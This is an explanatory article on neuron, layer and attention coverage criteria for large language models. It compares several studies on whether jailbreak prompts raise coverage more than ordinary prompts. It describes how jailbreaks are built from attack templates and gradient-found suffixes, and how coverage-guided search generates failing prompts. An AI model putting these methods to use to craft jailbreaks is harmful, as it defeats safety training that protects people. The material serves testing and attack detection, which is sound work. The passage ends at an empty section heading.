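# Neuron, layer and attention coverage in large language models: what the experiments show

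## What does it mean to cover a language model with tests?

A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have long used such rules to find the parts of a program that no test touches. Since 2017 researchers have applied the idea to neural networks, and more recently to large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. For a language model, the tests are prompts, and the criterion measures how much of the model's internal activity they exercise. That activity consists of the numbers the model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer.

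Much of the interest in coverage concerns jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded or wrapped in other text so that a model trained to refuse them may answer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, found that by most of the measures they tried, such prompts add more coverage than paraphrases of ordinary questions do. They proposed using this difference to detect attacks, choose tests and write new ones. Whether that works depends partly on how well coverage, which was developed for programs, applies to language models.

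### Code coverage

Google's *TotT* (2008), a short note for programmers, defines code coverage as a measure of which lines of source code the tests have executed. If a program has 200 lines and its tests run 150 of them, coverage is 75%. Programmers measure coverage because a test cannot find a bug in code that it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular hexadecimal number. Random testing will almost never pick that number, but a coverage report would show that the branch that handles it has never run, and a programmer could then write a test for it.

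A covered line can still contain a bug. For example, a line that divides a total by a count may run correctly in a thousand tests and crash the first time the count is zero. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, warn that coverage guarantees only that a test executed a line, and that chasing 100% leads to a false sense of security. They offer rough guidelines (60% is "acceptable", 90% "exemplary") but think the gaps in a coverage report are more informative than the overall percentage.

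Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how closely coverage follows the ability to find faults. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs, planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each suite caught. A suite with more tests tends to cover more code and catch more faults, so the two can be correlated simply because both increase with the number of tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault-finding was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative.

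Adding 500 prompts of any kind to an existing collection (the base suite) will probably raise coverage somewhat. This increase, called the coverage gain, means little unless we compare it with the gain from adding 500 other prompts.

### From lines to neurons

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but not the rules the network uses to tell a face from a car. Those rules are in the weights, which are learned during training.

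Line coverage is nearly useless for neural networks. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage (NC) instead, which is the share of all neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. In their toy network of eight neurons, a picture of a red car activates five, so neuron coverage is 0.625.

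They illustrate the danger of low coverage with the example of a clown. Suppose one neuron responds to noses and another to the color red, and the network mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Few test photographs contain a red nose, so the error stays hidden. The example also exposes a weakness in the measure. If the tests already include a red car and an ordinary face, neuron coverage counts both neurons as covered, and adding the clown would not increase coverage. Some later criteria count combinations of active neurons, so they would register the clown as new, but they would also register many harmless combinations.

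The analogy between an active neuron and an executed line assumes, among other things, that each neuron picks out a distinct feature, so that activating more neurons means using more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues cite research in support, though they concede in a footnote that a neuron cannot always be matched to a particular task. They tested the assumption on a 268-neuron network that reads handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit shared on average 74.2 of their roughly 84 active neurons, while images of two different digits shared 45.9. So different content does activate different neurons, but even images of different digits shared more than half of their active neurons.

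The analogy also treats crossing an activation threshold as the equivalent of running a line of code, which is a looser fit. A line that has not run contributes nothing to the result, but a neuron just below the threshold may contribute a good deal, because its influence disappears entirely only when its activation is zero. Testers also have to choose the threshold, and a higher one gives lower coverage from the same tests.

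The assumption that matters most in practice is that unfamiliar internal activity is a good place to look for faults. *DeepGauge* (2018) describes the argument that higher activation coverage explores more of a network's states and so gives a higher chance of finding defects. Pei and colleagues acknowledged that high coverage by itself may not induce many errors, so they also ran several networks on the same input and treated disagreement between them as the sign of an error.

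Later work on image networks gave reason to doubt neuron coverage before anyone tried it on a chatbot. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication study that added a larger model and sharper images, reports that coverage-driven methods were less effective than methods that follow the network's gradients (the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output most). *D-Score* (2023) cites evaluations in which higher neuron coverage was associated with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs.

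### Inside a language model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks. The small model OPT-125M has 12 blocks, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with about seven billion weights, has 32. Each block contains two layers. The attention layer lets each token use information from the tokens before it, so "bank" can have a different meaning after "river" than after "savings". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each token's numbers separately. Each layer adds its output to the numbers it received and passes on the sum.

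After the last block, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A tester looks at the activations, which are the numbers that the attention and MLP layers output along the way, and treats each position in a layer's output as a neuron.

An image classifier produces one set of activations per picture, but a language model produces a new set for every token it reads or writes. A tester must therefore decide which activations to count when measuring what an input covers. The last token of the prompt is a natural candidate, because its activations can draw on all the earlier tokens through the attention layers and are computed before the model has written anything.

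Someone who uses a chatbot through a website sees only the text it returns, while the activations stay on the company's computers. Testing that uses only inputs and outputs is called black-box testing. Coverage is a white-box method, which means it needs the model's weights and a way to record its activations as it runs. That is why the experiments use models with published weights, such as Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Pythia. A company could take the same measurements on its own closed model.

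### Refusals and jailbreaks

Training a model only to predict text does not specifically teach it to decline dangerous requests, so developers add a further round, called safety training, that does. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a request to write a convincing anonymous death threat. A direct request like this is a plain harmful prompt, and a safety-trained model should respond with a refusal, a reply saying that it cannot help.

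A jailbreak prompt makes the same request in another form. The attacker may wrap it in a template of instructions, or append a string of characters that an automated search has found to weaken the refusal. A prompt is called a jailbreak because of how somebody built it, and the model may still refuse it. It reveals a failure only when the model produces the harmful answer, so a thousand jailbreak prompts might reveal fifty failures in a given model or none.

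### Four studies

Most of the evidence comes from four papers. Zhou and colleagues took five criteria designed for smaller networks and computed them on four open language models. Their paper appeared in August 2024, and they presented it at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2025. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, August 2024) proposed nine new criteria based on attention, neurons and the model's uncertainty, and used them to look for false and toxic answers. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) measured activity along a few directions extracted from the model's responses to harmful prompts, instead of counting neurons. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined existing criteria on five transformer models, the family to which all these language models belong. It used adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model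 gets them wrong), while the others used jailbreaks or ordinary benchmark questions.

Wei and colleagues also object to the analogy itself. An attack on an image network typically shifts the pixels slightly until the picture crosses a decision boundary, and they think activation coverage suits that kind of weakness. Whether text is harmful, however, depends on its meaning and context. They argue that most neurons carry information unrelated to safety, so a criterion that treats all neurons alike mixes a small signal with a lot of noise. Although they were proposing a rival method, the objection has force without it, because a recipe and a sonnet will activate different neurons even when the model handles both correctly.

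### What coverage might be used for

Zhou and colleagues proposed three uses: detection, test prioritization and coverage-guided generation. These have different purposes and need different evidence, so success in one doesn't show that the others work, even though all three start from the same measurements.

Detection means deciding whether a single incoming prompt is an attack. It does not require predicting whether the attack would succeed. To show that a detector works, an experimenter must test it on prompts whose class is already known and show that it separates attacks from other prompts, including kinds of attack that were not in its training data. False alarms matter a lot because a detector that wrongly flags 3% of ordinary prompts would stop 30,000 in every million. Coverage is strictly a property of a test suite, and a single prompt has only activations, so Zhou and colleagues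 gave their detector the number of active neurons in each block.

Prioritization requires some ability to predict which prompts will make the model fail. Suppose a tester has 10,000 prompts but only has time to generate and judge answers to 500. Xie and colleagues define the task as choosing the subset most likely to trigger errors. The direct way to check a ranking is to run all 10,000 prompts, record which ones make the model fail, and count how many of those failures are in the ranking's first 500. That count can then be compared with the counts for a random order and for methods that take little compute, such as ranking by the model's own uncertainty. A useful ranking has to predict which jailbreak prompts will succeed. Telling jailbreaks apart from paraphrases is not enough, because the tester usually knows already which prompts are jailbreaks. Ranking also takes compute, since the model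 must at least read a prompt before anyone can measure its activations.

Coverage-guided generation creates new tests. In the version that Xie and colleagues describe, the program takes a prompt from a queue, alters it (for example, by swapping in a synonym or deleting a word) and runs the model on the result. If the answer is faulty, the program records the altered prompt as a failing test. If the answer is sound but coverage has risen, it adds the altered prompt to the queue for further changes. The program repeats this process until the budget runs out.

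Such a search should be judged by whether it finds more failures, or different ones, than another search using the same resources. A particularly useful comparison is the same loop with a random choice in place of the coverage check, because any advantage over it must come from coverage. Xie and colleagues compared their search with a random version of this kind and with AutoDAN, which evolves prompts using a genetic algorithm.

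Searching for higher coverage can turn up fewer failures but more varied ones. In one run on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues found 871 inputs on which their networks disagreed when they ignored neuron coverage, and 776 when they made it part of the goal. But the average distance between the new images and the originals rose from 237.9 to 283.3, and two further runs showed the same pattern. Pei and colleagues preferred the smaller, more varied set because tiny changes to one bad image can produce any number of others with the same cause. Thirty rewordings of one successful jailbreak prompt might likewise reveal only a single weakness, so a count of successes needs some check on how much they differ. Any comparison must also include the time spent recording activations, since a simpler search could have used that time to try more prompts.

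## How are the coverage criteria computed?

Running a model on a test suite gives a list of activations for each prompt at each layer. A coverage criterion reduces all these lists to a single number. Zhou and colleagues used five criteria: neuron coverage (NC), top-k neuron coverage (TKNC), top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), TensorFuzz coverage (TFC) and neural coverage (NLC).

To see how the criteria differ, suppose a model has a single layer of four neurons. Prompt A is an ordinary question, B is a paraphrase of it, and C is a jailbreak prompt.

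| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B (paraphrase of A) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C (jailbreak) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These activations are made up, and they make the jailbreak prompt look clearly different from the other two. Experiments are needed to show whether real jailbreak prompts differ in this way.

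### Counting neurons

Let S be the test suite, N the set of all neurons and a(n, x) the activation of neuron n on prompt x. For a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(S) = |{n in N : a(n, x) > t for at least one x in S}| / |N|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". With a threshold of 0.5, prompt A activates only neuron 1, so NC is 1/4. Adding B leaves it at 1/4, because B activates the same neuron. C activates neurons 3 and 4, which brings NC to 3/4.

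NC is the same whether a neuron's activation is 0.51 or 51, and whether one prompt or a thousand activate it. A strongly negative activation counts as inactive.

TKNC uses ranks instead of a threshold. In the definition from *DeepGauge*, top(k, l, x) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer l on prompt x, and coverage is the share of neurons that ever appear in such a set:

TKNC(S) = |union of top(k, l, x) over all prompts x in S and all layers l| / |N|

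With k = 1, neuron 1 ranks first on A and B, and neuron 3 ranks first on C. TKNC is therefore 1/4 after A, still 1/4 after B, and 2/4 after C. Neuron 4 passes the NC threshold on C but does not count toward TKNC, because neuron 3 is more active. If every activation on some prompt were below 0.5, no neuron would count toward NC, but the most active one would still count toward TKNC.

TKNP counts combinations. A pattern lists the top k neurons of every layer, so in a three-layer network with k = 2 it might be ({n1, n3}, {n5, n6}, {n8, n9}). The criterion is the number of distinct patterns in the suite:

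TKNP(S) = |{(top(k, 1, x), ..., top(k, L, x)) : x in S}|

where L is the number of layers. In the example it goes from 1 to 1 to 2.

With one layer and k = 1, only four patterns are possible. A real model has vastly more, because it has many layers and neurons, and a different top neuron in any one layer makes a new pattern. Zhou and colleagues set k to 1 for TKNP because with larger values every new input formed its own pattern. Even with k = 1, their base suite of 1,500 ordinary prompts produced 1,500 patterns in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. TKNP therefore equals the number of prompts in this case, and adding 500 more of any kind can raise it by at most a third.

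### Gains depend on the base suite

How much coverage a prompt adds depends on which prompts are already in the suite. In the order A, B, C, the paraphrase B adds nothing to NC. If B comes first, it adds 1/4 and A adds nothing. Either prompt is therefore redundant once the other has been added. The total NC is 3/4 in any order.

The jailbreak prompt C adds 2/4 to the NC of a suite that contains A and B. If the suite also contains a harmless prompt D, such as a request for a poem in an odd format, with activations (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7), then C adds nothing to NC, because D has already activated neurons 3 and 4. C is still just as much of an attack. It would still raise TKNC, since neuron 4 ranks first on D and neuron 3 ranks first on C.

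A ranking of prompts by coverage gain can change with the base suite and the criterion. Large suites leave fewer neurons uncovered, so prompts added later tend to increase coverage less.

### Distances and variances

The other two criteria that Zhou and colleagues used work with a whole layer at a time. TFC treats the layer's activations on a prompt as a point in space, with one dimension per neuron, and counts clusters of points. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), two outputs belong to different clusters if the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between them exceeds a set threshold. In practice, the first prompt starts a cluster, and each later prompt starts another if its point is farther than the threshold from all existing clusters. TFC is named after *TensorFuzz* (2018), a tool that uses an approximate search for the nearest earlier point.

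In the example, the distance between A and B is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0² + 0.1²), or about 0.17. C is about 1.04 from A and 1.01 from B. With a distance threshold of 0.5, TFC is 1 after A, stays at 1 after B, and rises to 2 after C. With a threshold of 0.15, B (the paraphrase) starts its own cluster, so TFC goes from 1 to 2 to 3. With a threshold of 1.1, all three prompts fall into one cluster and TFC stays at 1.

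The distance threshold determines whether a paraphrase counts as new. Zhou and colleagues adjusted it for model size, using 5 for OPT-125M, 50 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 500 for Pythia-12B and 1,000 for Gemma-2-27B-it. Their base suite formed 156 clusters in OPT-125M's attention layers and 65,116 in Gemma's. Since TFC clusters each layer separately, 1,500 prompts could form at most 69,000 clusters in Gemma's 46 attention layers. Almost every prompt therefore had its own cluster in almost every layer, which suggests that 1,000 was too small for that model.

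Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, proposed NLC because they thought the older criteria discard too much. A threshold turns a continuous activation into a yes or no, and counting neurons one by one ignores the way neurons in a layer vary together. NLC measures both. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero if neither pattern holds. For a layer with m neurons, the score is the average absolute value in the table of all variances and covariances:

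NLC for one layer = (1 / m²) × Σ |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i, j

where cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. Adding up the layers gives the score for the model.

A suite with only A has an NLC of zero, because a single prompt has no spread. Adding B raises it to about 0.0014, and adding C raises it to 0.043, about thirty times as much. NLC rises when an added prompt is far from the suite's average, and hardly changes when it is a close paraphrase.

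NLC can also fall when a test is added. If the suite starts with A and C, NLC is about 0.045. Adding B lowers it to 0.043, because the suite now contains two similar prompts and one different one, and is less spread out on average. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding a test should never lower coverage, since a new test cannot undo what earlier tests exercised.

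As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any input that does not increase the score. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In the order A, C, B, the program ignores B and the final score is 0.045. In the order A, B, C, it keeps all three and the final score is 0.043. Kim and colleagues found that order could reduce NLC by up to 10.42% in their experiments.

They also object that NLC has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. I find the first objection more serious for comparing suites, but a search program can still use NLC to look for unusual inputs, and Kim and colleagues accept that use. Adding tests never lowers NC, TKNC or TKNP, and the order of the tests does not affect their totals.

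### Criteria that need a known range

Three further criteria compare each activation with the range that the neuron showed on the model's training data. The tester first runs the training data through the model and records every neuron's lowest and highest activation. K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides that range into K equal sections and counts the sections that the suite reaches:

KMNC(S) = sections reached / (K × |N|)

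Each neuron has two regions outside its range, one below its minimum and one above its maximum. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) is the share of these regions that the suite reaches. Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) is the share of neurons that exceed their maximum.

If a neuron's training activations ranged from 0 to 1 and that range is divided into K = 10 sections, an activation of 0.93 falls in the tenth section and counts towards KMNC. An activation of 1.2 counts towards both NBC and SNAC, and one of −0.1 counts only towards NBC. KMNC is high when a test suite produces many different levels of activation, while NBC and SNAC are high when it produces extreme ones.

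Zhou and colleagues excluded all three criteria because finding the ranges would mean running a language model on its entire training data. They report that the hidden states (the numbers that pass from block to block) for 8,000 queries, or 0.0002% of the training data, took up 5.2 terabytes, which is 650 megabytes per query. At that rate, the full data would need about 2.6 million terabytes. These three criteria don't require storing all of that, though, because a program can keep a running minimum and maximum for each neuron and discard the rest. The remaining obstacles are the computing time and the fact that Zhou and colleagues did not have the complete training data.

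Ren and colleagues could use the range-based criteria because they fine-tuned their models (trained them further) on particular tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The training sets for their four classification tasks had between 25,000 and 550,000 examples, few enough to run through a model.

But ranges from a fine-tuning set describe only that task. An activation outside them may be new for news classification even if it was common in the much larger body of text on which the model first trained. Ordinary inputs also often pushed neurons out of range. A suite of 5,000 test examples that Llama 2 classified correctly had a SNAC of 0.451, which means that nearly half the neurons rose above the top of their range.

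The criteria also differ in how much memory and time they need. NC stores one yes-or-no value per neuron. NLC stores a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, or about 16.8 million entries for a layer with 4,096 outputs. TFC slows down as clusters accumulate because it compares each new prompt with the existing clusters. Much of the running time can come from how the criteria are programmed. Yuan and colleagues found that coverage calculations took over 80% of testing time with the published code for older criteria, and that rewriting them as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster.

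Ren and colleagues left out TKNC and TKNP because of their complexity, while Zhou and colleagues ran both. As a result, the two studies share only NC and NLC.

### LeCov's nine criteria

The criteria described so far are computed from one set of activations per prompt. Xie and colleagues instead take measurements at every token the model generates. Four of their criteria are based on attention, three on neurons and two on uncertainty.

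An attention layer contains several heads, which work side by side and each output a list of numbers. LeCov reduces each list to one statistic, divides the possible values of that statistic into k bins, and counts the bins that each head visits at any step of any answer:

coverage = bins visited, added up over all heads / (k × number of heads)

The four attention criteria use different statistics:

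- KMAC uses the mean.
- KVAC uses the variance.
- KKAC uses the kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest.
- KSAC uses the skewness, which measures how lopsided the values are.

Reducing each list to summary statistics makes the calculation manageable, but it discards the position of each number. The lists (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.2) have the same mean, variance, kurtosis and skewness, so all four criteria treat them as identical. NC and TKNC would record a different active neuron for each list.

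The neuron criteria extend NC and TKNC across multiple steps. Instant hyperactive neuron coverage (IHNC) is the share of neurons that exceed a threshold at one or more steps. Instant top-k neuron coverage (ITNC) is the share that rank among the top k in their layer at one or more steps. Frequent hyperactive neuron coverage (FHNC) is the share that exceed the threshold at more than r steps during a single answer.

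The last two criteria use only the model's output probabilities. KMEC divides the range of entropy into bins and counts how many of them the test suite covers. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many. KMLC does the same with the average likelihood of the output.

Xie and colleagues tested whether the values of the nine criteria change with the variety of the prompts. They generated suites of 1,000 prompts by altering 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers. The questions came from one, two, three or all of the benchmark's categories. On LLaMA2-7B, ITNC was 0.188 with one category, 0.202 with two, 0.217 with three and 0.321 with all of them. Nearly all the other values also rose, but KVAC on the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.0749 with one category to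 0.0708 with two.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the criteria reflect the model's functional features. The result shows that more varied questions produce more varied activity, but it does not involve faults. The criteria also had very different amounts of room to rise. With a single category, IHNC on LLaMA2-7B was already 0.908, while KMAC was only 0.080.

### What each study records

Two studies may apply the same formula to different activations. The table shows which activations each study used for its neuron-level measurements and the resulting coverage on Llama 2 7B.

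| Study | Activations | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Outputs of attention and MLP layers at the last prompt token | 0.51 (attention), 0.77 (MLP) |
| Xie and colleagues | Neuron outputs at every generation step | 0.91 to 1.00 (IHNC) |
| Ren and colleagues | Intermediate and final outputs of attention and MLP layers, averaged over the input tokens | 0.97 (classification), 0.89 (generation) |
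| Wei and colleagues | Hidden states from the middle layers, 15 to 18 | 0.99 |

When coverage is computed from only the last prompt token, each neuron has one chance per prompt to cross the activation threshold, however long the prompt or the answer. Using every generated token gives each neuron more chances in longer answers, such as 300 in a 300-token answer but only ten in a ten-token refusal. A jailbreak prompt that gets a long answer could therefore score higher than one the model refuses, even if no single generation step was unusual.

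Averaging can hide brief bursts of activity. If a neuron reaches 2.0 on one token and stays at zero on the other nineteen, its average is 0.1, which is below a threshold of 0.25. Ren and colleagues chose averages to reduce noise and get a stable measure of the whole input, but averaging could also hide the effect of a short suspicious phrase in a long prompt.

Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. Ren and colleagues count the joined outputs of the attention heads, the attention layer's final output after a further transformation, and two stages of the MLP layer. Zhou and colleagues count what each attention or MLP layer adds to the running sum. Wei and colleagues use the hidden states in the middle of the model for their own criteria, and also ran the five older criteria for comparison.

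### Why the raw values disagree

Zhou et al., Ren et al. and Wei et al. all report NC for Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25, but their values range from 0.51 to 0.99. Zhou et al. report a lower value than Wei et al., and the size of the suite cannot explain the gap. Zhou et al. used 1,500 prompts, while Wei et al. drew theirs from SorryBench, a collection of just over 400 harmful prompts. More prompts can only increase NC, so the larger suite should have produced the higher value.

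A more likely explanation is that the threshold means something different in each case. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.25 for the outputs of individual layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Because activations differ widely in size between models, they used 0.1 for OPT-125M, 0.75 for Pythia-12B and 50 for Gemma-2-27B-it. Wei and colleagues kept 0.25 but applied it to hidden states, which add up the outputs of many layers and are therefore probably larger. They also used 0.25 for Vicuna and Qwen, where NC rounded to 1.00. In Ren and colleagues' classification tests, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut Llama 2's NC from 0.966 to 0.371.

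NC was already 0.99 on that suite, so it could rise by only about 1% whatever prompts Wei and colleagues added. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence of how NC would perform with a suitable threshold.

TKNC has the opposite problem in their runs, where its value for Llama on SorryBench rounds to 0.00. Zhou and colleagues, also using k = 10, found 0.40 in the attention layers they measured. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, a value that rounds to 0.00 means that at most about 20 were covered. The first prompt alone covers ten, so mostly the same neurons must have ranked highest on each prompt. A rise of one third would add at most seven neurons.

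The NLC values differ even more. For Llama 2, Zhou and colleagues report about 6 million in the attention layers and 51 million in the MLP layers, Wei and colleagues report 3,820, and Ren and colleagues report 0.18 on their classification tasks. Variances grow with the square of the activations, so doubling every activation would quadruple NLC but leave TKNC unchanged.

Changes in coverage are safer to compare than raw values if the model, layer, token, threshold and base suite stay the same. Even then, the studies express changes differently. Zhou and Wei and their colleagues give them as a percentage of the base suite's coverage, whereas the main comparison in Ren and colleagues' paper subtracts one coverage value from the other. In the four-neuron example, the jailbreak prompt raises NC from 1/4 to 3/4, a gain of 200% by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

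## Do jailbreak prompts raise coverage more than ordinary prompts?

Jailbreak prompts raise coverage more than ordinary prompts by most of the five criteria, at least in the attention layers. The main evidence comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Coverage Criteria in Large Language Models*, another version of their ICSE paper. Adding 500 jailbreak prompts to a suite of ordinary questions raised neuron coverage (NC) by 15.23% on average across four models, while adding 500 paraphrases instead raised it by 3.16%. Results for the other criteria were quite different, and TKNP rose by about a third with either addition.

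### Clustering the hidden states

Before measuring coverage, Zhou and colleagues checked whether different kinds of prompt produced different internal states in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 200 prompts of each of four types: ordinary questions from Alpaca-GPT4, a dataset of everyday instructions for training chat models; paraphrases written by GPT-4; plain harmful prompts from AdvBench, a benchmark of malicious requests; and jailbreak prompts, which were AdvBench requests with suffixes from GCG, an automated search that uses a model's gradients.

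*Cluster Analysis Experiment*, a page on the study's website, describes how the researchers grouped the prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden state of the last token after a block's attention and MLP steps. They normalized the activations so that every neuron would carry similar weight. Then they applied principal component analysis, which replaces thousands of activations with a smaller set of directions along which the prompts differ most. Finally, they used k-means clustering to divide the prompts into k groups, with each prompt in the group whose average was nearest. The algorithm uses only the prompts' positions along these directions, without labels for the prompt types.

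The experiment looked at blocks 4, 9, 16 and 31 of the model's 32 blocks (counting from zero, block 31 is the last). In block 4, plain harmful prompts and jailbreak prompts fell into the same cluster, but they drew apart in later blocks. By block 31, plain harmful prompts, jailbreak prompts, and ordinary questions with their paraphrases formed separate clusters. The ordinary questions and their paraphrases shared a cluster in all four blocks.

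Zhou and colleagues interpret the final clusters as three kinds of behavior: answering normally, refusing, and producing harmful content. However, the labels describe how each prompt was built, and a GCG suffix is an odd string, so the separation could partly reflect the suffix rather than the behavior. The result in block 4 is somewhat against this explanation, because we would expect a difference in surface text to show up early, and the two harmful types were still together in that block.

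The clear clusters show that the hidden states contain information about the type of prompt, but they do not guarantee a difference in coverage. A clustering algorithm can use the size of an activation, for example, while NC records only whether it passes the threshold. Zhou and colleagues went on to test whether coverage criteria preserve the information about prompt type.

### The test suites

Their base suite contained 1,500 ordinary questions from Alpaca-GPT4, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". They made three larger suites by adding 500 paraphrases, 500 plain harmful prompts or 500 jailbreak prompts. GPT-4 again wrote the paraphrases, for example turning "What is the capital of France?" into "Name the capital city of France". The harmful and jailbreak prompts came from JailBreakV-28k, which pairs each harmful request with a jailbreak prompt built from it with an attack template.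 The clustering experiment took its jailbreak prompts from a different source.

Three more suites stayed at 1,500 prompts each. One replaced 500 ordinary questions with paraphrases, another with plain harmful prompts, and the third with jailbreak prompts. Because the number of prompts is constant, any change in coverage must come from the kind of prompt.

Zhou and colleagues ran all seven suites on OPT-125M and Llama-2-7B-Chat from Meta, Pythia-12B from the research group EleutherAI, and Gemma-2-27B-it from Google. The largest model has 216 times as many weights as the smallest. The models also differ in safety training. Zhou and colleagues describe OPT and Pythia as less aligned, meaning these two models often fail to refuse harmful requests.

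They chose the five criteria largely for practical reasons. Besides the range-based criteria, they ruled out surprise coverage, which compares the activations for each test with those for all the training data. They also ruled out two criteria that trace decision paths or causal links between neurons, because they thought these suited only small networks. However, Ren and colleagues ran a causal criterion on language models by restricting it to three layers.

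A good criterion, in their view, has to meet three requirements:

- **Redundancy:** Coverage should rise very little when paraphrases join the base suite, and fall when they replace ordinary questions.
- **Sensitivity to attacks:** Coverage should rise significantly when jailbreak prompts join the base suite.
- **Stability:** The criterion should behave consistently across models of different sizes and designs.

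They expected plain harmful prompts to raise coverage moderately, but did not require this because the response to such prompts depends on a model's safety training. The requirements have no numerical cut-offs, so readers could disagree about what counts as a small or a significant rise.

Zhou and colleagues' description of the paraphrase replacement is ambiguous. They write that they replaced 500 questions with "their synonymous counterparts", which would leave the suite with the same 1,500 meanings. But they expected coverage to fall because the suite would have fewer unique queries, which makes sense only if they kept the original questions alongside their paraphrases and removed 500 others. The second reading fits the results better, since NC and TKNC fell in the attention layers of all four models.

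### What the criteria recorded

The table shows the average coverage gain in the attention layers of the four models when 500 prompts join the base suite.

| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16% | 6.23% | 15.23% |
| TKNC | 7.50% | 11.31% | 17.37% |
| TKNP | 33.02% | 24.58% | 32.99% |
| TFC | 24.09% | 23.33% | 45.88% |
| NLC | 2.77% | 1.65% | 44.03% |

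These figures apply only to attention layers. In the MLP layers, for example, jailbreak prompts raised NC by just 2.96%.

NC and TKNC gave the most consistent results. In every model, paraphrases raised them least, plain harmful prompts raised them more, and jailbreak prompts raised them most.

| Model | Criterion | Base coverage | Paraphrases | Plain harmful prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
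| OPT-125M | NC | 0.37 | 1.94% | 3.60% | 7.94% |
| OPT-125M | TKNC | 0.79 | 2.46% | 4.15% | 8.55% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | NC | 0.51 | 3.20% | 10.37% | 18.87% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | TKNC | 0.40 | 8.10% | 14.95% | 19.74% |
| Pythia-12B | NC | 0.53 | 4.78% | 7.54% | 24.07% |
| Pythia-12B | TKNC | 0.19 | 10.74% | 14.39% | 21.19% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | NC | 0.30 | 2.70% | 3.40% | 10.05% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | TKNC | 0.06 | 8.69% | 11.76% | 20.01% |

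Llama-2-7B-Chat has about 131,000 neurons in its attention layers (32 layers with 4,096 outputs each). The base suite activated about half of them. Jailbreak prompts activated roughly 12,600 more, plain harmful prompts 6,900 more and paraphrases 2,100 more.

These percentage gains are relative to base coverage, so they can mislead when we compare models. For TKNC, jailbreak prompts raised coverage by 20.01% on Gemma and 8.55% on OPT. But Gemma's base coverage was only 0.06, so its gain amounts to about 1.2% of all its attention neurons, compared with 6.8% for OPT. OPT also had less room for gains because its base suite already covered 79% of the neurons.

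Jailbreak prompts raised NC most on Pythia, a model with little safety training to bypass. So the gain does not seem to require a prompt to overcome a refusal.

### Comparing with new ordinary questions

The replacement suites allow a fairer comparison between jailbreak prompts and ordinary ones than the paraphrases do. A paraphrase has a near-copy in the base suite, so it should add less coverage than a question on a new subject. The base suite has 1,500 ordinary questions, and the jailbreak replacement suite has jailbreak prompts in place of 500 of them. If coverage is higher in the replacement suite, the jailbreak prompts added more than the questions they replaced.

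NC was higher with the jailbreak prompts in all four models, by 4.99% on OPT, 14.46% on Llama, 18.03% on Pythia and 5.18% on Gemma. The average increase was 10.7%. TKNC was also higher in all four, by an average of 5.6%.

Against paraphrases, the jailbreak prompts led by an average of 12.1 percentage points for NC and 9.9 for TKNC. Against new questions, most of the NC lead remains, but the TKNC lead shrinks by nearly half. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because the 500 prompts join a suite of 1,000 in one and 1,500 in the other. A good part of the TKNC lead in the main comparison seems to come from the paraphrases being near-copies, and any set of new questions would probably have raised TKNC more than they did.

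Replacing ordinary questions with plain harmful prompts barely changed coverage on average. NC fell by 0.1% and TKNC by 1.0%, though on Llama NC rose by 3.99%. Harmful content alone therefore added little to coverage in most of these models. The jailbreak prompts also contain harmful requests, so their extra coverage probably comes more from the wording around the request.

### Do all five criteria recognize attacks?

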